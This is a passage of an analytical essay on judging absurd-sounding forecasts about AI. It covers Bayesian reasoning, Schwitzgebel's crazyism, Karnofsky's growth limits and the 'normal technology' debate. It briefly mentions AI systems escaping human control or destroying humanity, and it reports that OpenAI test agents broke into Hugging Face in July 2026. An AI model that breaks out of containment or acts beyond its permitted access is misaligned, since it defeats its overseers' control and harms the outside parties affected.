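Prices are well calibrated when a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so long shots cost too much and favourites too little. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month ahead. A 10-cent contract implies odds of 1 to 9. If we take a as 0 for simplicity, raising those odds to the power 1.32 gives about 1 to 18, a chance of 5%. Discounting may explain part of the gap between 10% and 5%, since anyone who bets against a 10-cent long shot has to tie up 90 cents for months to win 10.

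A forecaster might conclude that exciting long shots deserve somewhat less credence than enthusiasts give them. But lowering a probability from 10% to 5% is very different from calling the event impossible, and some long shots do happen. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* describes a Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. One case doesn't show that 3% was wrong, since about one in 33 contracts at that price should pay out.

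These markets also differ from forecasts about AI. Most contracts settle within days or months, and the exchanges list them because people will bet on them, whether or not they sound absurd. About 38% of the settled contracts in Le's Kalshi data ended in Yes, so the typical contract is far more plausible than a claim that people laugh at. Prediction markets can show how well traders handle small probabilities, but not how often true claims about the distant future sound absurd.

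### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

People who dismiss a strange forecast often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Sagan popularised this maxim in a 1979 book, while discussing levitation and visits by alien spacecraft. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace and to David Hume's essay on miracles.

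Hume argued that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. In Bayesian terms, a claim becomes more likely than not when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the prior odds against it. A claim with a prior of 10% needs a ratio above 9, and one with a prior of one in a thousand needs a ratio above 999. In this form, the maxim is correct and applies to every claim. Calling a claim "extraordinary" just means that its prior is low, so anyone who invokes the maxim still has to say how low and why.

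Laplace's example of an extraordinary event was drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. Suppose a witness who is right 99.9% of the time reports that this happened. The report is 999 times as likely if the ball was black as if it was white. Since the prior odds that it was black were 1 to 999,999, the posterior odds are about 1 to 1,000, and the witness is almost certainly mistaken.

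A report can still be believable when its prior is low. Suppose instead that the million balls carry different numbers, and the same witness reports number 417,302. The prior is again one in a million, but a mistaken witness could have named any of the wrong numbers, so the chance of getting this particular number by mistake is only about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a billion, and we can be 99.9% sure that the report is true. The strength of a claim as evidence depends on how readily people would make it if it were false. A startling forecast about AI can attract attention and investment even if it is wrong, so it is weaker evidence than a report of an arbitrary number.

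The evidence can also come from many modest observations. Ten independent observations, each four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of about a million. Deming similarly argues that extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations, and that science has no separate, superior kind of evidence.

Deming also argues that a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of existing evidence directly contradicts it, and that being new or contrary to the consensus is not enough. He is right to focus on the evidence against a claim rather than on how absurd it seems. But most new ideas fail even when no observation contradicts them, so a novel claim can still have a fairly low prior. A large body of evidence may also come from conditions that don't test the claim. Deming mentions someone who has spent a lifetime in the tropics and hears that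 water can turn solid. This person has seen liquid water thousands of times, but never at a temperature low enough to test the claim. Two centuries of economic growth at a few percent a year may be similarly weak evidence about an economy in which machines do the research, since growth in all of those years depended on human researchers.

### When the argument may be broken

A reader can find a conclusion absurd without seeing anything wrong with the argument for it. The impression may then be evidence that the conclusion is false, or that the argument contains a mistake the reader hasn't found. The difference matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

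Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for a hidden mistake. They were concerned with scientific reports on catastrophes, including the fear that particle accelerators might threaten humanity. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

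The formula also applies to arguments for strange conclusions. Suppose a forecaster reads an argument for explosive growth by 2050. She would give explosive growth a 60% chance if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't, and she thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 32.5%. If a critic then shows her a fatal flaw, she should fall back to 5%, the probability she would have given without the argument. She has lost a reason to expect explosive growth, but the flaw gives her no reason to go lower.

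Ord and his co-authors suggest estimating P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, by multiplying three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If the forecaster gives the theory of growth 90%, its application to AI 60% and the arithmetic 95%, she gets 51%. Even the arithmetic deserves some doubt, since one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying.

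An impression of absurdity can change her confidence in both the argument and the conclusion. Suppose the invented long-range detector, which goes off for 60% of true claims and 90% of false ones, responds only to the conclusion. If explosive growth sounds absurd to her, her probability for it falls from 32.5% to about 24%, and her probability that the argument is sound falls from 50% to 45%. With the everyday detector, they would fall to 2.5% and 31%. So she can reasonably suspect a mistake she can't find, but how strongly she should suspect it depends on how often true conclusions of that kind sound absurd. One application of Bayes' rule makes both changes, so she would count the same impression twice if she first lowered her confidence in the argument because its conclusion sounds absurd, and then lowered her confidence in the conclusion for the same reason.

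Arguments that something can't happen are open to the same doubt. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that his argument that AI systems could never escape human control is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it isn't. The risk is zero if the argument is sound, so his overall probability should be 10% of 20%, or 2%. He could lower it with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If that one also has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If he would still put the risk at 20% in that case, his overall probability drops to 0.2%. Ten more versions of the original argument wouldn't reduce the original 2%, because they would all share the same weak premise.

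## What follows when something contrary to common sense must be true

People judge absurdity one claim at a time. When a claim seems absurd, the listener shifts probability to its denial, which she usually pictures as the ordinary course of things. In metaphysics, the study of the fundamental nature of reality, there may be no ordinary alternative. Schwitzgebel developed crazyism for questions of this kind, above all how the mind relates to the material world.

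### Bizarre and crazy

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) calls a position bizarre if it is contrary to common sense, meaning that most people without special training confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put that belief into words. A view can be unpopular without being bizarre, because people may doubt it only mildly. A bizarre view can also be true. Relativity theory implies that a twin who flies off at nearly the speed of light and returns will have aged less than the twin who stayed home, and physicists have excellent evidence for it.

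A position is crazy, in his technical sense, if it is bizarre and the evidence does not compel us to believe it. One of his examples is the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago. A position can stop being crazy as evidence accumulates. The claim that the Earth circles the Sun was crazy when Copernicus made it, but later evidence made it merely bizarre, and today most people take it for granted.

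A crazyist about a topic expects at least one of its central truths to be crazy in this sense. Schwitzgebel writes in his short post *Crazyism* that we may have good reason to believe that one of five theories is true, even though each is crazy. He suggests the interpretation of quantum mechanics as a possible example. On the "many worlds" interpretation, someone who sees an atom decay has an equally real counterpart in another world who sees it stay intact. If every viable rival is just as strange and no better supported, crazyism is correct about quantum mechanics.

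Schwitzgebel needs two theses to defend crazyism about the mind. The first, universal bizarreness, is that every well-developed theory of how the mind relates to the material world conflicts with common sense somewhere. The second, universal dubiety, is that none of these theories compels belief.

### Why no system of metaphysics is commonsensical

Schwitzgebel's case for universal bizarreness starts from the history of philosophy. In his 2024 book *The Weirdness of the World*, he writes that in more than thirty years of reading he has never found a broad account of the nature of things that didn't end in apparent absurdities. He includes the accounts of philosophers famous for their common sense. Thomas Reid, who led the Scottish "common sense" school in the 18th century, held that material objects cannot cause anything, or even keep their shape, unless immaterial beings regularly intervene.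 He also thought that vegetables have immaterial souls.

Schwitzgebel considers three explanations for the lack of a commonsensical metaphysical system. The first is that such a system would be too dull to attract anyone, but a few philosophers would surely want one, if only as a foil for their own theories. The second is that metaphysics is difficult and nobody may have worked out such a system yet. But philosophers have been trying for centuries, and their systems have not become steadily less strange. Some of the most thorough metaphysicians, such as Leibniz and David Lewis, built some of the strangest.

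He prefers the explanation that common sense is incoherent on these questions. If people's ordinary beliefs about mind and matter cannot all be true, then any consistent theory with enough detail must contradict some of them. Dualism, the view that people have immaterial souls as well as bodies, is a good example, because a dualist has to say which creatures have souls. If only humans do, and the soul is what has experiences, then dogs feel nothing. If everything has a soul, so does a lone hydrogen atom. If there is a sharp line, it might fall between toads and frogs. If souls come in degrees, a snail might have half a soul. Most people can see that a dualist must choose one of these answers, but they find all four hard to believe.

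This is an inference from a historical pattern, so a single thorough system that never contradicted common sense would count against it, and Schwitzgebel invites readers to find one.

### The materialist's choice about pain

Materialism, the view that everything is made of material stuff, may not sound bizarre when stated in general terms. It becomes strange when a materialist has to say something specific, such as what it is to be in pain.

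The simplest answer is that pain is a particular state of the brain. In that case, a Martian with hydraulic valves instead of neurons could never be in pain, however much it screamed and writhed, and an octopus probably couldn't be in pain either.

If the materialist defines pain as whatever state tends to result from damage to the body and tends to make the creature withdraw and protect itself, the Martian can be in pain after all. But so could a vast network of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills, if someone arranged it correctly. The definition also excludes a "madman" whom Lewis imagined, whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics.

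To include both the Martian and the madman, Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that normally plays the role of pain in its population. But then whether a man is in pain depends on other people. As Schwitzgebel points out, a tyrant in agony could cure himself by killing everyone in whom his brain state plays the role of pain and sparing a minority in whom it plays the role of a tickle. Some materialists define "normally" by the creature's past instead. Two physically identical people could then both be screaming while only one of them was in pain.

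So the materialist must deny that the Martian feels pain, accept that the beer cans do, or make pain depend on other people or the distant past. Schwitzgebel claims only that materialists haven't found an alternative that respects all our ordinary judgements, not that he has proved there is none. He makes a similar case against the other broad options. Idealists hold that only minds exist, which is itself bizarre. The remaining philosophers look for a compromise or say that the dispute is meaningless, and he finds their views bizarre too.

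### Why none of the theories compels belief

Schwitzgebel's first reason for doubt is that the experts disagree. Nobody has read all the arguments the other side relies on, and every philosopher has opponents who are better informed or more skilful in some respect. He asks readers to imagine defending their favourite theory in a seminar room for six hours against the leading philosophers of mind, joined by Aristotle, Hume and Kant. Anyone who doesn't expect to win should admit their grounds for the theory are less than compelling.

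Philosophers also lack a good method for settling the question. The writer Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to refute idealism, but idealists also expect kicking a stone to hurt. A brain scanner wouldn't help either, because idealists and materialists predict the same readings. Materialists often appeal to simplicity instead, but a world containing only minds is arguably even simpler.

The third ground is our ignorance of the universe as a whole. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics and whether other universes exist, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can be sure how minds fit into a universe we understand so poorly.

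He concludes that probably none of the four broad options (materialism, dualism, idealism, and the compromises and rejections) deserves a credence much above 50%. In his view, some theories still deserve almost no credence, such as the theory that people have immaterial souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth birthday. He also thinks it reasonable to favour some of the four options over others, partly on grounds of common sense, even though common sense can't settle the matter.

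### Wild theories and their critics

In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel replaces "crazy" with "wild" and calls a topic a "theoretical wilderness" if something wild must be among its core truths. He keeps the central argument but gives more attention to cosmology, and now explicitly advises readers to spread their credence over a wide range of bizarre options. He also stresses that common sense changes, and jokes that after generations of patient teaching people might find even Lewis's metaphysics obvious.

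The essay *Philosophers' folly* blames philosophy for the contradictions in common sense. It argues that common sense includes how people use their beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. People apply each belief in the setting where it belongs, and a contradiction appears only when a philosopher collects beliefs from different settings and draws long chains of inferences from them. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported something similar of the Azande in central Africa. Their beliefs about witchcraft seemed contradictory to him, but they took no theoretical interest in the contradiction, and nothing in their lives forced them to confront it. According to the essay, philosophers arrive at crazy theories because they view human life from too far away, as if from the Moon.

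This may well explain how people live comfortably with conflicting beliefs. But it doesn't help someone who has to decide between general theories, because she has already left the settings where those beliefs work.

Schwitzgebel's definition of common sense is also very broad. It covers people's belief that they have hands, as well as their confident reactions to Martians and beer cans, which most people have never thought about. If it covered only beliefs like the one about hands, a theory could imply something odd about Martians without contradicting common sense, and universal bizarreness would be harder to establish.

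### Moore, Kelly and the case for common sense

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether common sense can help settle philosophical disputes. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, van Woudenberg and Peels count Reid and the 20th-century philosopher G. E. Moore among those who thought it could, and Immanuel Kant among those who thought we should never appeal to it. Moore started from things he took himself to know, such as that many people have lived on Earth, and rejected any theory that implied otherwise.

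Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, defends this approach. Some metaphysicians hold that no lifeless object large enough to see exists, and therefore that there are no tables. Moore's followers reply that there are tables, so the theory is false. Many philosophers agree that there are tables but find the reply dogmatic. Kelly thinks they are ignoring evidence. A detective has to use every fact she knows about a murder, and a philosopher who knows that there are tables should likewise use that knowledge when judging a theory that denies it. The argument applies only to what people really know, not to their prejudices, though Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge.

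Kelly argues that a theory without tables also conflicts with countless other common-sense beliefs, about mountains, aeroplanes and so on. Some of these add almost nothing to the case against it. If denying that there are twenty-dollar bills already counts against the theory, denying that there are ten-dollar bills shouldn't count again. But the beliefs concern very different subjects, and people arrived at them in very different ways, so together they amount to a large and varied body of evidence. A critic who counts "conflicts with common sense" as one small objection among others overlooks this.

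Kelly agrees that science has overturned some deeply held beliefs, and he thinks it could do so because scientific theories can make surprising predictions that come true. Suppose someone gives a strange theory a credence of one in 1,000. She thinks a certain observation has a 90% chance of occurring if the theory is true, and one chance in 10,000 if it is false. If the observation occurs, its likelihood ratio is 9,000, and her credence rises to about 90%. Kelly points out that we won't wake up tomorrow and find we have nowhere to sit, so the theory that there are no tables can't gain support this way.

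Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, objects that observations alone did not overturn common sense even in physics. Special relativity implies that two events can be simultaneous from one point of view and not from another. A rival theory makes the same predictions but keeps the commonsense belief that events either are simultaneous or are not. Most physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler, so they rely on a philosophical principle about simplicity. If one such principle can outweigh common sense, Rinard argues, a purely philosophical argument might do so too. She seems right that common sense can be outweighed. But her example does not refute Kelly's main point, since physicists would not have considered either theory without a great many observations.

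### Lewis and the incredulous stare

Lewis defended common sense, though he also held views that conflicted with it. *Elusive Knowledge* (Lewis 1996) begins with things that we all know and that it would be absurd to doubt seriously. Leiter Reports (2024), a philosophy blog, quotes another passage, in which he imagines a philosopher who discovers a proof that time is unreal or that there are no people. Lewis thought such an argument was far more likely to contain a mistake than to have a true conclusion.

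Yet he also defended modal realism, the theory that every way the world could have been is the way some world really is. In *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, Bricker (2014) explains that donkeys talk and pigs fly in some of these worlds, and that the donkeys there are as real and solid as ours, though we can't travel to them. When Lewis first proposed this, many philosophers responded with what he called an incredulous stare. In *David Lewis*, Healy (2002) describes it as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps with some ridicule, but no real counterargument.

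Lewis said that he did not know how to refute a stare, but he accepted that disagreement with common opinion counted against his theory. He argued that the theory's benefits outweighed this. According to *Modal Realism*, a set of course notes from Oberlin College, the main benefit is that philosophers find it very useful to treat "possibly" as "in some possible world". Lewis thought that if our best theory needs such worlds, we should believe in them.

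Lewis also tried to reduce his theory's conflict with common sense. When someone at a party looks in the fridge and says there is no more beer, they mean in the house, not in the universe. Lewis thought that people who say there are no talking donkeys similarly mean that there are none in our world, and he agreed with them. His theory therefore leaves everyday claims true, whereas a proof that there are no people contradicts a great many of them. This makes his two attitudes easier to reconcile, because although both theories sound absurd, his conflicts with less of what we know.

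### Choosing among absurd options

Moore's reply to the theory that there are no tables works because the alternative, that there are tables, is believable. But someone who rejects materialism because it implies that a system of beer cans could be conscious has to move her credence to dualism, idealism or another view that also violates common sense. Schwitzgebel concludes that common sense can't settle the matter, since every candidate conflicts with it.

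A short derivation shows when this is correct. Take scenarios H₁, H₂ and so on that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Let pᵢ be the prior of scenario Hᵢ, and let rᵢ be the likelihood ratio of its degree of absurdity:

rᵢ = P(Hᵢ sounds this absurd | Hᵢ is true) / P(Hᵢ sounds this absurd | Hᵢ is false)

Suppose also that the impressions are independent once we know which scenario is true, so that how absurd one scenario sounds gives no information about how absurd the others sound. We also assume that a false scenario is equally likely to sound absurd whichever of the others is true.

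If H₁ is true, all the others are false. The probability of the whole set of impressions is then the chance that H₁ would sound as it does if true, multiplied by the chance that each of the others would sound as it does if false. This equals r₁ times the product of the "if false" chances for all the scenarios, including H₁. If H₂ is true instead, the probability is r₂ times the same product. The product cancels when we compare them:

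posterior odds of H₁ to H₂ = (p₁ / p₂) × (r₁ / r₂)

So only the ratio of the r values matters. If two scenarios are equally absurd, the odds between them don't change. To get the probabilities, we multiply each prior by its r and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster has three scenarios with priors of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
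| Prior | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Only B and C seem absurd (r = 1, 1/4, 1/4) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| All three seem equally absurd (r = 1/4 each) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A seems less absurd than B and C (r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 67% | 20% | 13% |

If only B and C seem absurd, the forecaster should become much more confident in A. If all three seem equally absurd, she learns nothing from her impressions and keeps her priors. But if A seems less absurd than the others, she should raise her credence in it from 50% to about 67%. Common sense can therefore help her choose among options that all violate it, provided that some violate it more than others. This fits Schwitzgebel's concession that credences may be unequal and Kelly's point that theories can contradict common sense to very different extents.

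The forecaster will go wrong if she treats the scenarios one at a time. Suppose all three are equally absurd and she applies the ratio of 1/4 to each separately, as if the alternative were ordinary. She lowers A from 50% to 20%, B from 30% to about 10% and C from 20% to about 6%. Her probabilities now add up to only 36%, although she is certain that one of the three will happen.

She may also be comparing scenarios described in different levels of detail. Materialism sounds sensible until someone asks about pain, and a forecast can sound sensible because nobody has described what daily life would be like if it came true. If A seems ordinary only because it is vague, the 80% in the table is a mistake and should go back to 50% once she fills in the details and finds A as absurd as the others.

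If something absurd has to happen, a particular scenario's absurdity is a weaker objection to it, but not an argument in its favour. The scenario still needs a decent prior or good evidence, and a forecast as arbitrary as the seventeen-minute soul would have neither.

### From metaphysics to forecasting

Schwitzgebel's argument for crazyism is about the mind, the cosmos and quantum mechanics. It extends to forecasts about AI only if forecasters have an exhaustive list of scenarios, every scenario on the list is bizarre, and the evidence doesn't compel belief in any of them. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on facts about AI.

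A forecaster can easily underestimate the need for an exhaustive list. Suppose she has overlooked an unremarkable fourth possibility that should have had a prior of 10%, which leaves 45%, 27% and 18% for the other three. If those three have an r of 1/4 and the fourth has an r of 1, the probability of the fourth rises from 10% to 31%. She can make any list exhaustive by adding "something else", but that entry may include an ordinary future. Schwitzgebel also has a catch-all, for compromises and rejections, and he had to argue separately that the views in it are bizarre.

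Forecasts also differ from metaphysical theories because we eventually learn whether they were right. Idealists and materialists can disagree forever about Johnson's stone, but by 2050 economists will know whether the world economy grew by more than 30% in any year before then. Some evidence will arrive well before that, since rival forecasts often imply different things about the next year or two. Suppose two scenarios are equally absurd and equally likely, but a development has a 60% chance of occurring under the first and a 20% chance under the second. If it occurs, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first. A strange forecast can thus become more credible when its surprising predictions come true, which Kelly thinks can happen in science but not in metaphysics. Doubt about which forecast is right may therefore last only a few years, whereas Schwitzgebel expects doubt about the mind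 to continue for the foreseeable future.

Schwitzgebel argues that every theory of the mind is bizarre because people's beliefs about the mind contradict one another. Common sense about the future may instead fail because it is out of date. The usual expectations are that the economy will grow by a few percent a year, machines will remain tools and people will go on doing the research, and these could all come true together. Someone who thinks that every possible future is bizarre therefore can't use Schwitzgebel's explanation. She has to show from evidence about technology and the economy that the ordinary future is unlikely, or that it becomes strange when described in detail.

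A sceptic cannot simply borrow Moore's defence either. Moore knew that he had hands, and if Kelly is right, he was entitled to use that knowledge against any theory that denied it. Nobody knows in the same way that the economy will not double in three years during the 2040s. People expect it not to, and two centuries of growth figures support that expectation, but they would have to weigh those figures against any evidence that conditions will change.

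## Whether every forecast about AI is in fact absurd

If every possible future were bizarre, a forecaster would have no reason to look for a normal one. Karnofsky argued for something close to this in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), though on a very long timescale.

### Three views of the galaxy

Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that productivity will explode by 2100, and that humans or their digital descendants could begin to settle the galaxy soon afterwards. Settling it at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years, which he considers a large overestimate. On this view, people alive today are among the first of a vast number of people, and our star, out of hundreds of billions, will be the one that produces the beings that fill the galaxy. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and says he doubted such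 claims for years for that reason.

A more cautious person might agree that settlement will happen but expect it to start in 500 years, or in 100,000. That would hardly make our position less special. On a chart 2,000 pixels wide that covered the roughly 15 billion years from the beginning of the universe to the end of settlement, each pixel would stand for more than seven million years, so a delay of 100,000 years would be invisible.

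Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that nobody will ever settle the galaxy, perhaps because it is impossible, nobody will want to, or humanity will die out first. But he thinks it would also be wild to call this outcome overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology or about people's choices over many thousands of years. Even human extinction might not rule out settlement, since an AI that destroyed humanity could settle the galaxy itself.

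Karnofsky connects this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no extraterrestrials in a galaxy with so many stars. He can imagine less remarkable situations, such as living in a crowded galaxy and reading about its settlement in history books, or living in a world where space travel and computers seemed forever out of reach. Instead, settlement looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He thinks the most likely explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

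Karnofsky's argument doesn't fully support its title. By "wild" he mostly means that we would occupy an improbably special place in history, whereas Schwitzgebel uses "bizarre" to mean contrary to what most people confidently believe. Karnofsky finds the sceptic's certainty wild, rather than the future the sceptic predicts, and most people would find nothing strange in a future where humans never leave the solar system. He gives good reasons to be unsure about the distant future, but he doesn't show that every distant future offends common sense.

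### Eighty-two more centuries

The case is stronger for economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. After 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The galaxy contains about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms on a high estimate of its mass, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Most of those atoms are too far away to reach in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. Energy may run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

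Growth must eventually slow down or collapse, and if it speeds up first, it will reach its limits sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or grow by 30% a year for about 600. Karnofsky concludes that this century is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports that some readers found 8,200 more years of growth obviously impossible, while others asked why people couldn't keep improving their lives without using more material. The second group has a point, because economic output measures what people pay for, and a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky had argued in the original post that packing several of today's economies into each atom is imaginable, but only if life changes far more than it has in all of history. People who expect growth to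 continue this way are therefore predicting a strange future too.

### From 10,000 years to ten

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky sums up a common reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" He replies that what we do now may affect the enormous number of people still to come, and that a long view corrects our sense of what is normal. No creature had cars, cranes or aeroplanes until about a hundred years ago, yet people in the street now find them unremarkable.

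That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that things will stay as they are, but it doesn't tell us when they will change. The long run can be strange even if every decade in it is ordinary. Suppose growth fell evenly from 2% a year to zero over the next 5,000 years. The economy would end up about 4 × 10^21 times its present size, far below Karnofsky's limit, and growth would slow by only 0.004 percentage points per decade, too little for anyone to notice in their lifetime.

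How likely is present growth to end soon, if we know only that it can't last? If it must end within 8,200 years and every year is equally likely, the chance that it ends in the next ten is about 0.1%. Someone could instead assume that we are at a random point in the whole period of fast growth. If the period has already lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

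With 200 years behind us, this gives about 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25. On either assumption, the next decade will probably look ordinary.

Karnofsky has one argument that links the long run to this century. Economic growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and a curve that David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted to the record implies infinite growth before 2100. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits. But Roodman's choice of curve is disputed, and growth has been fairly steady for several generations. Karnofsky describes his post as basic observation and leaves the detailed reasoning about AI, including who bears the burden of proof, to later posts.

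### The case for slow change

The best candidate for a forecast that isn't absurd comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI changes society only when people use it, and that every step between a new model and its widespread use takes time. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

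"AI as Normal Technology" cites about 50 uses of software to predict how people will behave or what will happen to them, in areas such as crime and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The paper also compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can kill people. Research on drugs or economic policy faces similar limits, since societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

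One slow step can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. Suppose the clinical trial takes 20% of the time needed to develop a new drug, and AI completes everything else instantly. The drug arrives in a fifth of the time, and a better AI can't speed it up further unless it shortens the trial.

Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expected the world in 2027 to be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and that nobody knew what AI's social effects would be in three to five years. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

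### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome most of these obstacles. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions.

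They also doubt that the limits on how quickly AI can develop and spread are fixed. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because current methods need so much data. They argue that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. They agree that progress will be continuous, but compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

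In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that such figures exaggerate adoption. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

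The surveys asked different questions, so both sets of figures could be right. The disagreement is about which step is slowest. If clinical trials, courts or regulators cause the delays, the boldest doctors make little difference. But if AI companies can automate their own research, they may make a lot of progress before they meet such an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating research wouldn't be enough, because a system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself.

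In November 2025, Kapoor and others from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One side expected AI to transform the world within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, and the other expected gradual growth. But both sides agreed that AI would matter about as much to the economy as the internet, that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

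### After the events of 2026

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They had written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since their view is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. Adoption is the better test of it. Vinsel told an audience of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

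Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety have fared worse. The guide said that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard, even without giving it the right aims. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that a leading developer could fail to contain its own systems during a test, though it doesn't prove that control is impossible, and better precautions might have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, and after 2026 that is a reasonable position.

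Narayanan has also changed his emphasis. In 2025 he and Kapoor argued that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, and put their doubts about this in a footnote. In his July 2026 keynote he made self-improvement an explicit exception. He also said that jobs would be radically different, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some critics, including the blogger theahura (2026) in *AI is not a normal technology*, think the argument has come down to whether AI can learn to do everything a human can do, only better. Theahura sees no reason why it couldn't. But this question leaves out how long adoption would take. Even if AI could do every job by 2030, employers, customers and courts might take decades to let it do them.

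### Rival readings of history

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the wider dispute to different beliefs about how technology develops. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In their view, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

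The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential progress throughout history. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same trends follow S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Early data can't settle the disagreement. A standard S-curve falls below pure exponential growth by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is only 5%, so anyone who doesn't know where the ceiling is will struggle to tell the two curves apart.

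Both camps have made bad predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected the pace of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, because they need machine intelligence to be possible, history to be a reliable guide and progress to remain exponential. But a forecast of steady growth also needs assumptions, and it becomes harder to believe the further ahead one looks. In their own model, growth is steady only when innovations keep pace with the bottlenecks that hold them back. They cite a study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort would have to double equally often to maintain the same rate of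 progress. By 2050 it would have to be about three and a half times today's level, which is easy to imagine. A century from now it would have to be about 200 times today's level, and it is hard to see who would do the work except machines.

### What "normal" has to cover

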